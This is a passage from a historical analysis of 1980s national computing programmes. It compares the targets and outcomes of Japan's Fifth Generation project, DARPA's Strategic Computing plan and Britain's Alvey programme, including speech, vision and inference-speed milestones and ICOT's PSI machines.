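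In the initial stage, JIPDEC gave support tools priority over every other theme. It wanted workstations that ran Prolog and Lisp, a network to connect them, and software for designing chips. The researchers were also to write a first specification of the project's core programming language, based on Prolog, and to collect grammars and sample conversations for the later translation and question-answering systems. They would also simulate six competing designs for the new computer and build some experimental hardware.

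The intermediate stage was for building small working systems that met the interim targets in the table. The researchers would reduce the six computer designs to three, build a dataflow machine with 100 processors that could run 50 million instructions a second, and shrink the workstation onto VLSI chips. They would use what they learned from these systems in the final specifications for the software and hardware.

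In the final stage, the planners would choose one or two designs, build the full prototypes, and combine inference, knowledge storage and conversation in one family of computers with a common language. JIPDEC wanted chips with 10 million transistors for these machines and expected them to become available around 1990.

The plan left much of the hardest work to the last three years. Between the interim and final targets, the translation vocabulary had to grow 20-fold, the picture collection 10-fold and the number of data items in the knowledge base 100-fold. The dataflow machine had to become 20 to 200 times faster. Larger vocabularies and knowledge bases also require people to write and check more entries, and faster hardware does not automatically speed up that work.

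JIPDEC thought a rigid target unsuitable for long-term research, so it allowed the project to amend its final targets during the intermediate stage. It wanted the interim targets to be clear enough for people to judge the project by, and it considered discovering a dead end early no less important than success. This flexibility makes the project harder to judge, because a revised target may reflect sensible learning, an earlier forecast that was wrong, or both.

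### Intelligence that would "approach that of a human being"

JIPDEC wrote that intelligence would improve greatly in fifth-generation systems, to "approach that of a human being", which seemed to promise far more than the table. The sentence comes from a general description of the concept and includes no year, task or test. A reader could still reasonably have taken it as a promise for the 1990s, because JIPDEC did not hedge it and had given dates for the prototypes.

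A later passage makes that reading unlikely. In it, JIPDEC expected the project to meet its own target in ten years, but saw this as part of a series of steps leading "ultimately" to information processing comparable to the human brain. The numerical targets fit this more modest reading. A translation program that left a tenth of the work to editors and a Go program that played like a good amateur would have been impressive in 1990, but neither would have come close to general human intelligence. The sentence is best treated as an aspiration, though the planners were partly to blame for the misunderstanding.

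The wording was stronger by the time it reached Western readers. In Gaines's quotation from the conference proceedings, intelligence improves to "match" that of a human being. The planners in Tokyo wrote "approach", both in the 1981 report and in the official summary that followed in March (JIPDEC, 1982). Either the proceedings used a different verb or Gaines miscopied it. The difference matters because a machine can approach human intelligence while remaining far below it.

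A sceptical writer in The New York Review of Books argued that the project's chances depended on what people meant by intelligence. If words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, he thought the prospects of anything like full success were "very dim", but he expected the Japanese to build some remarkable hardware in the coming decade. The plan included precise measures of hardware but hardly any of understanding.

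As for the almost human robots that JIPDEC predicted, Japan had a separate national project for robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*.

### What ICOT took on in 1982

ICOT started with a much narrower programme than JIPDEC had proposed. It had 40 researchers, or about one and a half for each of JIPDEC's themes. It could commission research from companies and universities, as JIPDEC had recommended, but it still had to concentrate on a few areas.

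According to Gaines, ICOT's short-term objective was to produce tools, chiefly two machines. The first, due in December 1983, was a sequential inference machine that would run logic programs one step at a time at 30,000 LIPS. That was less than a third of the speed JIPDEC had specified for even its simplest logic machine, and within the range it gave for existing computers. The speed makes sense if the machine was mainly meant for researchers to write logic programs on. The second machine, a parallel inference machine, was scheduled for late 1984 and would "ultimately" reach 1 billion LIPS. ICOT kept the top of the 1981 speed range but gave less prominence to translation, speech and pictures.

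Its stated purpose remained broad. In a 1983 passage that Gaines quotes, ICOT aimed at "knowledge processing systems" that would draw on AI, software engineering and pattern processing, and would benefit all humankind. The institute's November 1984 report on its initial stage, ICOT (1984), included a chapter by Fuchi called "Revisiting Original Philosophy". The title suggests he felt a need to restate the project's purpose.

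Later official descriptions emphasised foundational technology. *Outline of the Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project and ICOT activities* (1989) describes the purpose as a new computer technology that would provide a basis for knowledge systems. Kurozumi (1991), in *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results*, stressed "parallel processing and inference technologies". Both accounts come from late in the project, so they may partly reflect what had gone well by then, but they are consistent with the machines ICOT chose to build first.

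The 1981 application targets are therefore fair evidence of what a committee organised by MITI thought possible by 1990, but weaker evidence of what ICOT undertook to deliver. ICOT did adopt the speed target, which can be checked directly against the measured speeds of its machines.

### The version that reached the West

Some Western accounts exaggerated, but *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) described the project as an effort to develop "highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s". Feigenbaum and McCorduck were more dramatic, opening their magazine version with the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, whose treatise on war, they noted, Japanese naval officers had memorised during the Second World War. The planners had written about national advantage, but also about translation helping people of different countries understand each other.

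Some newspapers confused the Fifth Generation project with MITI's supercomputer programme, a more serious error because the two had different purposes. According to Gaines, the supercomputer programme began in January 1982, was to last eight years and aimed for 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. Supercomputers had an established market, whereas the Fifth Generation project was meant to create machines with hardly any market beyond the small one for Lisp machines.

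The confusion was understandable, because JIPDEC's own themes included an arithmetic machine. JIPDEC wanted it to have 1,000 processors and reach about 1 billion operations a second, a tenth of the supercomputer programme's goal. Papers released by the CIA show that in early 1983 a White House science official asked government agencies whether their need for a "big number cruncher" differed from their need for an even bigger AI machine, and what a successful Japanese fifth generation and supercomputer would mean for them.

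Even accurate accounts could leave different impressions of the inference target. The Japanese plan gave a range of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. Gaines gave the top of that range, while at least one popular account gave only the bottom, which was a tenth of the speed.

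## What DARPA promised, year by year

Most of the AI targets in DARPA's plan of 28 October 1983 are tied to individual years, which makes them easier to check than JIPDEC's interim and final targets. The planners started with vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, four branches of AI they thought were ready to use. The three military applications were meant to show what these could do together.

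### The milestones

The table uses US fiscal years, which begin the previous October, so a 1986 milestone fell due by the end of September 1986.

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain with crude objects | 100 separate words from a known speaker, in severe noise and moderate stress | Handle some commands, data entries and questions, for instance to a database |
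| 1988 | Match landmarks with a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, in low noise and stress | Understand paragraph-length reports on one subject, such as air threats |
| 1989 | None | Connected speech from any speaker, 200 words and strict grammar, in severe noise and high stress | None |
| 1990 | Match landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | None | Hold a conversation with the user about a planning task |
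| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from any speaker, 10,000 words and natural grammar, in moderate noise and low stress | None |
| 1993 | None | None | Understand streams of text, explain them and help several users plan |

The promised speech vocabulary drops from 1,000 words in 1988 to 200 in 1989 because DARPA was planning for two users. A fighter pilot needed few words, but the computer had to recognise them through a face mask, in noise of up to 115 decibels, while the aircraft pulled several g. A naval commander's staff worked in a quieter room and needed a much larger vocabulary.

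These speech milestones specify the vocabulary, the speaker and the noise, but not how many mistakes the computer was allowed to make. The vision milestones are even vaguer because DARPA did not define "simple" terrain or "crude" objects. It was stricter about the program for reading military text, which had to classify messages, pick out the main events and retrieve information with at least 95 per cent accuracy.

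DARPA wanted expert systems with 30,000 rules that could run 12,000 rules a second. It also wanted them to run at up to five times real time, simulating 100 seconds of a battle in 20. Together, the two speeds imply 60,000 rules a second, compared with 50 to 100 for the average system in 1983. *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, dates the fivefold speed to 1993. DARPA commissioned the book, but Roland and Shiman ended the contract after DARPA withdrew its support.

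The target of 30,000 rules was nearly five times the number XCON had in 1987, after eight years of growth. DARPA planned to ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck with tools that would take knowledge directly from experts, text and data, but it did not say how much faster these tools should make knowledge acquisition.

DARPA also set dates for hardware. Machines for signal processing, the repetitive arithmetic that prepares radar, sonar and camera data for use, had to reach 1 billion operations a second by 1986 and 1 trillion by the end of the decade. The first vision milestone was also due in 1986, so researchers could not count on having the new machine while they wrote the programs.

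### The three applications

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was supposed to cross up to 50 km of country without a driver. It would plan a route from a digital map and use landmarks to work out where it was. If it met an unexpected obstacle, it would find a way round and update the map. At its destination, it would inspect the area, pick out targets in the camera images and report what it found.

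The expert system for navigation needed about 6,500 rules firing 7,000 times a second, which was about three times as many rules as the average 1983 system had and at least 70 times its speed. The vehicle's computers had to fit in 6 to 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 200 to 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt. DARPA estimated that this meant cutting the size, weight and power of existing systems by a factor of 10 to 10,000.

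DARPA described the vehicle as moving at up to 60 km/h, but its schedule set separate targets for roads and open country. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the vehicle was supposed to start at up to 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and reach 80 km/h by 1990. Off the road, it was supposed to start at 5 km/h in 1987 and reach only 10 km/h by 1989, a speed at which a 50 km cross-country mission would take five hours.

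Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, first proposed an underwater vehicle. It would have had simple controls and no obstacles or terrain to negotiate, but the Navy already had secret research programmes in underwater navigation. Roland and Shiman report that he reluctantly agreed to a land vehicle for the Army. This made vision, one of the hardest problems in AI, essential to the most prominent of the three applications.

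The Pilot's Associate was meant to take over routine cockpit chores and do some things no pilot could, such as detecting the subtle early signs of a malfunction. Each pilot would train his own, for example by telling it to adjust the controls to his preferred sensitivity if a wing was damaged. It would also include the tactics of experienced pilots, so it could help a beginner on the first day of combat, and it would share some of what it learned with the associates in other aircraft.

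DARPA gave few numbers for this assistant. It estimated that just monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems could take several thousand rules, and that the computer would have to process them perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed. The Good Science Project, which advises on research policy, calls the original description "quite vague". DARPA had to commission further studies, which settled on five expert systems for mission planning, aircraft status, situation assessment, tactics and communication with the pilot. The plan did include a good test, which was to compare pilots' performance in mock combat with and without the assistant.

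The battle-management system was meant for the commander of an aircraft-carrier group. It would display the forces on both sides and list the enemy's possible intentions in order of likelihood. It would then propose courses of action, simulate each one and explain the probable outcome. Once the commander chose one, the system would write the operation plan, send it out and watch for signs that the battle was departing from the simulation. After each phase of the fighting, it was supposed to revise its own rules based on the results.

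DARPA could build on an existing project to put expert systems aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, but it acknowledged that no system yet directly helped commanders generate options or weigh uncertainty. It also left planning and reasoning out of its list of yearly objectives, although this application depended on them most. DARPA considered them less developed than vision and speech.

### How DARPA estimated the computing power

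| Task | Estimated speed |
|---|---|
| Cockpit speech, first demonstration | 40 MIPS |
| Natural language for battle management | About 1 BIPS |
| Expert systems for battle management, with 20,000 rules | 10 BIPS |
| Speech with a 10,000-word vocabulary | About 20 BIPS |
| Vision for the land vehicle | 10 to 100 BIPS in one chapter section, 1,000 BIPS in another |

For comparison, the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran at 30 to 40 MIPS. By these estimates, recognising a commander's speech would take twice as much computing power as planning a battle.

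DARPA made its estimates for the land vehicle by scaling up laboratory programs. The best-documented case is the university robot mentioned earlier, which needed 15 minutes (900 seconds) of computing per metre of corridor. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers a metre in about 0.7 seconds, so the robot would need a computer about 1,300 times faster to keep up, which is close to DARPA's rounder figure of a thousand. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres a second, it would need one 15,000 times faster.

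Both figures are for a robot running the same program in the same corridor. DARPA expected future vehicles to face more complex scenes and do other work on the way, so the real requirement would be higher.

Its arithmetic for the land vehicle is harder to follow. In the section on vision, DARPA estimated that the vehicle needed 1 trillion operations a second and that affordable machines ran at "below 100 million". It then called for a 10<sup>6</sup>-fold improvement, but going from 100 million to 1 trillion takes a factor of only 10<sup>4</sup>. The digitised text of the plan prints the factor as "106", which is too low because it would give only about 10 billion operations a second. The same text loses the superscript from other powers of ten, so DARPA almost certainly meant 10<sup>6</sup>.

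The planners were probably thinking of a much slower machine than their wording suggests. They put the speed of Lisp machines at just over 1 MIPS, and a trillion operations a second is a million times 1 MIPS. A baseline of about 1 MIPS would also help explain the lower estimate of 10 to 100 BIPS. If the corridor robot's computer ran at that speed, a machine 15,000 times faster would run at about 15 BIPS.

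This would correct the multiplication error but would not explain the gap between the two estimates. DARPA said the trillion operations would satisfy the vehicle's "long-range objectives", so the larger figure may allow for harder scenes or later missions. Even so, its estimates for the vision system range a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000 BIPS, so they are only a rough guide to the computer DARPA needed.

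The estimate for battle management is more plausible than it first looks. At 60,000 rule firings a second, 10 billion instructions per second (BIPS) allows about 170,000 instructions per firing. A firing took tens of thousands in 1983, but DARPA expected later rules to be much more complex.

All these calculations are about speed, but faster computers would help only if the programs worked. Existing vision programs recognised objects only in very specific settings. DARPA wanted them to cope with shadows, partly hidden objects and unfamiliar angles, and said this would require significant advances in how programs represented and used knowledge. Scaling up the corridor robot does not show how long those advances would take.

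### Why a single processor would not do

DARPA expected better circuits to make computers at most 30 per cent faster each year. At that rate, speeds would rise from 40 MIPS in 1983 to only about 420 MIPS by 1992. They would reach 10 BIPS in about 2004 and a trillion operations a second in about 2022. On this assumption, only parallel machines could meet the vision milestones on time. If single processors improved much faster, the case for building special parallel machines would weaken.

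DARPA planned to build six to eight prototypes of general-purpose parallel computers, compare them, and then develop two or three of them further. It aimed for machines with 1,000 processors. Such a machine could reach 10 billion instructions per second if each processor contributed 10 million instructions per second (MIPS), which was demanding but below the speed of the best single machines. To reach a trillion operations per second, it would need 1,000 MIPS from each processor, at least 25 times the speed of the best single machines.

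DARPA did not expect to rely on general-purpose processors alone. The first stages of vision apply the same simple operations to every part of an image, which makes them easy to divide among many small processing units. DARPA planned to start with these stages and move on to later ones, such as identifying objects, once it understood the problems better. For the early prototypes, it cared less about raw speed than about whether adding processors made the machine faster. Its example was a machine with 100 processors that ran 50 times as fast as a single processor. At the same efficiency, a 1,000-processor machine would need 20 MIPS from each processor to deliver 10 BIPS.

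### The pyramid, and the argument over it

DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid. Infrastructure, such as computer networks and services for making chips, was at the bottom. The layers above it were, in ascending order, microelectronics, computer designs, intelligent functions such as vision and speech, and the three military applications. The overall goal, a broad base of machine-intelligence technology, was at the top.

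Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, disagreed about what would make this pyramid work. Kahn believed in technology push, in which progress starts at the bottom, with better chips leading to better computers, then better AI programs, and finally useful applications. Cooper preferred technology pull, in which the applications come first and set the requirements for everything below. For example, if a vehicle has to drive at 60 km/h, vision researchers can work out how quickly their programs must run, and computer designers can work out how fast a machine to build.

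In a September 1982 draft, according to Roland and Shiman, Kahn proposed a six-year programme costing $648 million to $730 million. He expected only one or two specific military applications to get properly under way in that time. Cooper presented the idea to members of Congress and their aides, who liked it but warned him that he would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal to get that much money. Cooper told Kahn to include convincing military uses.

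Kahn's next draft, in May 1983, had more military uses and many more numbers, but it allotted applications only $130.5 million of the $689 million planned for the first phase. Some of its targets were stricter than those DARPA eventually published. It called for a 500-word vocabulary in very noisy places such as a cockpit, whereas the October milestone for severe noise was 200 words. It also included a logic machine that would perform 100 million inferences a second by 1990, matching the low end of Japan's target.

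Cooper was still dissatisfied. In September, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper had Lynn Conway rewrite the plan. Conway, a computer scientist known for her work on chip design, had joined DARPA the month before. Her version made the applications the driving force. Kahn thought it "inflammatory" and agreed to supply the timelines only if the plan carried no names.

Kahn had a good argument against promising applications by set dates. He compared research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West, since the explorers could not have described beforehand what they would find. But Cooper also had a point, because funders cannot tell slow progress from failure in a programme without dates or uses. He was probably right about the politics too, given what he had heard in Congress.

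A military need can direct research without dictating every step, so Roland and Shiman's view that the two approaches are incompatible, and that the conflict ruled out a successful programme, seems too strong as a general rule. They also identify a more specific problem, which is that managers had to start designing an application before the research it depended on had produced anything. The managers could wait and miss their milestones, or use existing technology and give up much of the pull that was supposed to drive the research. According to the Good Science Project, Cooper could not delay the applications for years because they were the political justification for the money.

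### Who chose the dates, and how firm they were

To draw up the timelines, Kahn asked computer experts around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough funding. He told them to be ambitious but realistic. Roland and Shiman note that most of the experts were researchers DARPA already supported. They knew the subject best, but they also stood to gain from a programme that promised a lot.

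DARPA pushed for a more ambitious land vehicle schedule than researchers wanted. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped define the applications, and his colleague Ronald Ohlander asked experienced vision researchers for reasonable milestones. Kelly thought their figures were much too cautious and, as he later put it, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers protested, and he settled for a schedule that he considered too easy, although the researchers, who would have to do the work, still thought it was too hard. Ohlander called it "a real stretch".

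DARPA hedged its timelines with general caveats. It warned that they were not a closed "PERT" chart, which gives each task a fixed place in a sequence. The Navy had developed that planning method for its Polaris missile submarines. DARPA's timelines left room for new opportunities and for choosing between competing technologies later. DARPA said it was planning a range of technology rather than a particular computer. It had been franker in a July 1983 draft, where it admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs".

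These caveats let DARPA replace one computer design with another without breaking a promise. They are a weaker excuse for missing a vision or speech milestone, because those milestones specify what a machine should be able to do rather than how it should be designed.

The Defense Science Board task force, which reported in December 1984, thought DARPA was "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to drive and measure the research. But its members disagreed about how soon the applications would arrive and how useful driverless vehicles would be in combat. According to Roland and Shiman, two members dissented more broadly. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favoured the glamorous over the "do-able". He would have backed powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Robert Everett, president of the research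 organisation MITRE, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers.

The task force also gave an example of how far a laboratory demonstration could be from a system that lives depended on. The demonstration might have 100 rules and a day to respond, while the real system would need 10,000 rules and have one second. DARPA hoped parallel computers could close that kind of gap in speed, a factor of 86,400. But someone would also have to write a hundred times as many rules, and the task force warned that this could cost more than the hardware and everything else combined.

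## What Britain's Alvey committee promised

The committee that John Alvey chaired in 1982 wanted a stronger British computer industry, more trained people, and collaboration between companies and universities. It set no date by which a machine would drive across country, translate documents or advise a pilot. A few projects later set targets for what a machine should do, but most of these targets were loose.

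### Why Britain declined to join Japan

The Japanese hoped to recruit foreign academics to the Fifth Generation project, but they invited no foreign companies to the Tokyo conference. They presented the project as academic research for the good of mankind. The computer industry abroad saw the project as a bid for industrial leadership, according to *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a doctoral thesis that drew on interviews with 61 people. Many thought the invitation was a way to exploit foreign ideas and distract from complaints about Japanese trade practices.

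Some British researchers also had their own reasons for wanting a national programme. In September 1981, a month before the conference, the Science and Engineering Research Council was planning to cut its spending on microelectronics research by 25 per cent over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas, who worked at one of its laboratories, decided the best way to fight the cut was to propose something much bigger. AI researchers were lobbying too. Their field had lost the confidence of British funders after a critical report by James Lighthill and, according to *Lighthill 1973 Report*, took almost ten years to recover.

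The Japanese therefore gave these researchers a strong argument for something they already wanted. In January 1982 Clarke chaired a four-day workshop at Abingdon, which all six members of the Tokyo delegation attended. The participants concluded that Britain had to bring its own organisations together before considering work with Japan or the European Community. They proposed spending £250 million over five years, focused solely on intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), the British name for AI. At the end of the month, leaders of the computer industry heard the proposal and asked for a committee to examine it.

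### The four technologies

The Alvey committee reported in September 1982. It chose four "enabling technologies", which companies could use in many different products:

- **Chips:** designing and making very large-scale integrated circuits.
- **Software engineering:** methods and tools to make programming as precise as other kinds of engineering.
- **IKBS:** programs that use inference to apply knowledge to a task, including expert systems.
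- **The man-machine interface:** speech and image recognition, better displays, and research into what makes computers easy to use.

John Alvey wanted to start with the market. *The Alvey Programme* (Ostler (1990)), a review of a book co-written by the programme's director, quotes Alvey's recollection that he argued for this for about an hour at the first meeting and then gave up. Keliher found that some civil servants agreed with Alvey but the companies preferred to start with the technology. Britain thus chose the technology push that Kahn had wanted at DARPA. The scientist Lord Flowers told the House of Lords that this was the programme's greatest deficiency. A minister replied that the immediate customers for the research were British companies, which had helped to plan it (Hansard (1984)).

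The committee also shifted money away from AI, as the two sets of estimates in Keliher show:

| Item | Abingdon workshop, January 1982 | Alvey committee, September 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | £65 million | £90 million |
| Software engineering | £30 million | £70 million |
| Demonstrators | £30 million (IKBS only) | £58 million |
| Man-machine interface | £5 million | £44 million |
| IKBS research | £30 million | £26 million |
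| Computer-aided chip design | £45 million | £25 million |
| Education | None | £20 million |
| Communications | £8 million | £19 million |
| Other, including management | £37 million | None |
| **Total** | **£250 million** | **£352 million** |

IKBS research fell from 12 per cent of the total to 7 per cent. One likely reason is that the committee had several members from chip companies but only one academic, Roger Needham of Cambridge, who joined after the first meeting. Keliher also reports that some of the most powerful people involved strongly opposed an emphasis on IKBS. The cut did not last, and by 1987 the programme had spent at least £33 million on IKBS.

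According to Ostler, the committee's members agreed that they had offered an outline rather than a precise plan, particularly in choosing the four technologies. Brian Oakley, the programme's director, nevertheless appointed a director for each technology. By April 1984 his staff had published detailed strategies for three of the four and received more than 200 applications for support (Hansard (1984)).

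### Who would pay

Accounts disagree on how government and industry were to share the cost, partly because some confuse the committee's request with what ministers approved. The committee wanted the government to pay roughly two-thirds of the total. The government would cover all of universities' research costs. It would cover 90 per cent of companies' costs for research whose results needed to spread widely and 50 per cent for the rest.

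Keliher's introduction mentions a request for 90 per cent of the whole £350 million, but this is inconsistent with the committee's own figures. The government's two-thirds share would have been about £233 million. After paying for £50 million of university work, it would have had £183 million left for the companies' £300 million of research. If it paid 50 per cent of the cost of most of that research, it could pay the 90 per cent rate on only a little over a quarter.

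Jenkin, the industry secretary, rejected the higher rate in April 1983. He argued that companies paying only a tenth of the cost would not be committed enough, and that the research might lose touch with their needs (Hansard). The government would instead pay for all the university work and half of the companies' work. Its share came to £200 million, or 57 per cent of the total, leaving £150 million for industry. Ministers gave the Lords the same figures in January 1984, so they are the best ones to use. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* puts industry's share at "almost half", which is a little high.

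The lower rate also affected who would set the goals. Lord McIntosh, speaking for the opposition, argued that companies paying half the cost would want research that served their own interests. He thought the programme's director should decide what was needed, as he believed happened in Japan. Lord Nelson, a former chairman of GEC, pointed out that each project involved many companies. McIntosh accepted this but said the companies were still proposing the projects (Hansard). His objection was reasonable, since it would have been hard to set one national target for machine intelligence before knowing what companies would offer to fund.

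### What "pre-competitive" meant

Ministers called Alvey "pre-competitive" research, meaning work that rival companies could share before they began competing to sell products based on it. For example, two chip makers might develop a better manufacturing method together and then each use it to make its own chips. The committee thought collaboration was easier the further the research was from a finished product. The committee never defined "pre-competitive", though, and Keliher found that the closest it came was "basic research". One scientist he interviewed did not know whether the term meant speculative research or work in areas with no products yet.

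This made it hard to say in advance what would count as success. If the public programme stopped before the product stage, its managers could not promise that people would be using a particular kind of machine by a particular year. Companies would have to pay for that stage themselves, and might have good commercial reasons not to. Yet Jenkin had justified the programme to Parliament by saying it would lead to products Britain could sell.

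It was also hard to tell what difference the money made. Bill Fawcett, who directed the work on chips, said that if Alvey was paying GEC and Plessey for things they would not have done otherwise, then either Alvey or the companies had got something wrong. Ostler quotes this as a sign of unease about the programme's purpose. If the companies would have done the work anyway, a successful result would not show that the programme had achieved anything.

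### The IKBS strategy

The committee proposed a ten-year programme for IKBS, twice as long as the one the government funded. The proposed programme aimed to promote research in every aspect of the subject, make sure the results were developed, and stimulate the production of prototypes. Keliher called these aims "extremely vague", and they did not specify what any prototype should be able to do.

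A team of mostly academics, led by John Taylor of a naval research establishment, wrote the detailed strategy. It had four parts: research themes, demonstrators, shared facilities, and an "awareness" campaign to interest companies. Researchers formed clubs for knowledge-based systems, logic-based programming, computers designed for such programs, speech and natural language, and vision. The awareness campaign included a scheme that sent company employees to Imperial College or the Turing Institute in Scotland for six months to learn skills in intelligent knowledge-based systems by working on projects useful to their employers.

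These were sensible ways to build up a small field, but they did not specify how well a machine should perform. Lord Lyell, the minister answering for the government in the Lords, described Alvey as a programme with "specific technical objectives". That was probably truer of other parts of the programme than of IKBS. Keliher noted that the IKBS objectives, unlike those for chips and software, did not identify a product or tool. Ostler, who was responsible for IKBS at the industry department from 1988 to 1990, wrote that even the idea of a ten-year schedule had been completely lost by then.

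Some participants made bolder forecasts, though these were personal or company views rather than official targets. *The ICL Fifth Generation Programme* (ICL Technical Journal, 1987), by two engineers at the British computer maker ICL, predicted that in the 1990s people would take for granted being able to consult wide-ranging stores of knowledge from homes, shops and vehicles. Oakley expected expert systems to enter every significant walk of life, but gave no date. ICL's strategy director, J. M. Watson, declined to predict when the new technology as a whole would have a major effect on users.

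### The demonstrators

The large demonstrators were the closest British equivalent to DARPA's three applications. They were meant to apply the new technologies to practical problems and open up markets in five to seven years. Clarke, who ran this part of the programme, received 22 proposals, commissioned studies of seven and chose four. A fifth project joined later. The rejected proposals included an aid for tactical decisions in aircraft, which resembled DARPA's Pilot's Associate, and a replacement for divers in offshore oilfields.

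| Demonstrator | Stated target | Partners | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-driven word processor | Type from dictation, with a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words | Plessey; Edinburgh, Loughborough and Imperial College | 1989 |
| Social security benefits adviser | Help people claim benefits, officials assess claims and policymakers revise the rules | ICL, Logica, Department of Health and Social Security; Surrey, Lancaster and Imperial College | Early 1989 |
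| Design to Product | Turn a design into a finished product with minimal human intervention | GEC, Lucas CAV, National Engineering Laboratory; Edinburgh, Leeds and Loughborough | About February 1990 |
| Mobile information systems | Portable telephones for voice and data, automatic traffic bulletins, fault diagnosis for electricity engineers and secure electronic mail | Racal, Electricity Council, Transport and Road Research Laboratory; Surrey, Loughborough, Sussex, Cambridge and Thames Polytechnic | End of the five-year programme |
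| Networked systems (ANSA) | Let computers from different makers work together on one large task | British Telecom, GEC-Marconi, Plessey, ICL, Racal, Information Technology plc, Olivetti, Digital Equipment Corporation and Hewlett-Packard | About 1990, on a four-year budget |

The word processor had the most ambitious target. Plessey aimed for a vocabulary of 20,000 words by 1989, twice what JIPDEC wanted by 1990 and DARPA by 1992. The project's estimated cost was £7.5 million. After about 18 months, the team had built in a 5,000-word lexicon.

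A computer with a 20,000-word lexicon can still fail to recognise many of those words, and the target as Keliher reports it includes no error rate. It also doesn't specify whether the user could speak naturally or had to pause between words. DARPA's speech milestones at least specified the speaker, the noise and the stress. Plessey stopped work in 1987, two years before the target was due.

The benefits adviser was a better test of expert systems because the job required so much knowledge. Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues write in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* that the law on Supplementary Benefit, a payment for people whose income did not meet their needs, filled about 600 pages. The clerks who applied it had no formal legal training and relied on a handbook of similar length.

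The project began in April 1984 with a consortium that had 35 staff by 1987. They planned four systems:

1. A claimant adviser would help people find out which benefits suited their circumstances.
2. A forms helper would guide them through an application and skip questions that did not apply.
3. A local office system would help officials find the relevant rules and past cases, and record the reasons for each decision.
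4. A policy adviser would look for inconsistencies and "traps" in the rules. For example, someone might choose the benefit that looked better at first and then be unable to move to a higher one.

*Support for Policy Makers* (Bench-Capon, 1987) described work on the policy strand at the project's halfway stage. According to Keliher, the project leader dreamed of people checking their entitlements on machines as simple to use as an arcade game, placed in libraries and hypermarkets. The formal commitment was more modest. E. C. P. Portman of ICL wrote that the team would test its systems in "friendly environments, real or simulated", then rebuild and retest them before the project ended in early 1989. He expected many claimants to find applying easier, but did not say how many or how much easier.

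### Which goals could be scored

A milestone can be scored if it specifies a task, a level of performance and a year. Of the demonstrators, only the word processor came close to meeting this standard, and a fair test would still have needed an agreed error rate. The benefits adviser had a clear task and an end date but no required level of performance. The Surrey team tested its forms helper against paper forms, but someone would still have had to judge whether the improvement was large enough.

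On skills, an opposition spokesman told the Commons that the Alvey committee had asked for 150 new academic posts and 800 undergraduate places. For the first year, 1983–84, the government provided 70 university posts and 1,000 postgraduate studentships (Hansard, 1983). This was just under half the posts requested, and the studentships did not meet the request for undergraduate places.

Ministers promised every participant a mailbox on the electronic mail network, but only about 600 of the nearly 2,000 people in the programme ever registered, according to Keliher.

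The success of Alvey's collaboration is hard to judge. Keliher listed 103 IKBS projects, of which 47 involved both companies and academics, 49 only academics and 7 only companies. The committee had not said how many projects should be joint, so there is no target to compare the 47 with. The count also does not show whether the partners learned from each other.

Ministers cared most about competitiveness, which was the hardest aim to assess. The committee expected Britain's trade deficit in information technology to reach at least £1 billion by 1990 if nothing changed. Jenkin could have promised to reduce it by a set amount but did not. Even if he had, exchange rates and the fortunes of a few large companies could have moved the deficit more than any research programme. When the National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* appeared in March 1988, the benefits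 adviser still had about a year to run and Design to Product nearly two.

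## What Japan's parallel inference machines achieved

ICOT built three kinds of computer in turn. The PSI was a single-processor workstation, the Multi-PSI linked 64 such processors, and the parallel inference machine (PIM) came in five models with up to 512 processors. By 1992 ICOT had reached 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the speed range that JIPDEC published in 1981, though it was counting a different kind of step from the one the planners had intended. It had also dropped most of the application targets.

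### The PSI workstation

ICOT's researchers needed the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI) to write large logic programs. They wanted it to match the fastest system of the time, a Prolog compiler on a DEC mainframe. The PSI first ran in December 1983, as ICOT had scheduled. According to Koichi Furukawa's summary of the project in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), it reached about 35,000 logical inferences per second, a little above the planned 30,000. In *1983–1993*, a survey of that decade's Prolog systems, Van Roy (1993) thought the PSI's main advantage was its 80 megabytes of memory, which was huge for the time.

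The PSI-II followed in December 1986. It had a processor made of VLSI chips, took up a sixth of the space of its predecessor and ran at 330,000 LIPS. That speed was already within the range JIPDEC had wanted from a personal machine by 1990. Manufacturers shipped more than 500, mostly to ICOT. The PSI-III, which first ran in late 1990, was two to three times faster than the PSI-II.

Measured in LIPS, the PSI-II was nearly ten times as fast as the first PSI, but Van Roy puts the average gain at only three to four times. The test program probably explains much of the difference. By convention, builders of Prolog systems measured LIPS with a tiny program that reverses a list of 30 items in 496 inferences. Nearly all of these inferences simply copy one item from one list to another, and designers worked especially hard to make that operation fast.

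### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT began with Prolog but found it a poor fit for parallel machines because of the way Prolog searches. Here are three facts:

```
conducts(silver).
conducts(copper).
cheap(copper).
```

Suppose a user asks Prolog for a cheap material that conducts electricity. It tries silver first, fails to show that silver is cheap, then goes back and tries copper. This "backtracking" requires it to remember untried alternatives and undo whatever it concluded from silver. That is manageable on one processor. On a parallel machine, other processors may already be working from the assumption that the answer is silver, and the system would have to find and cancel all that work.

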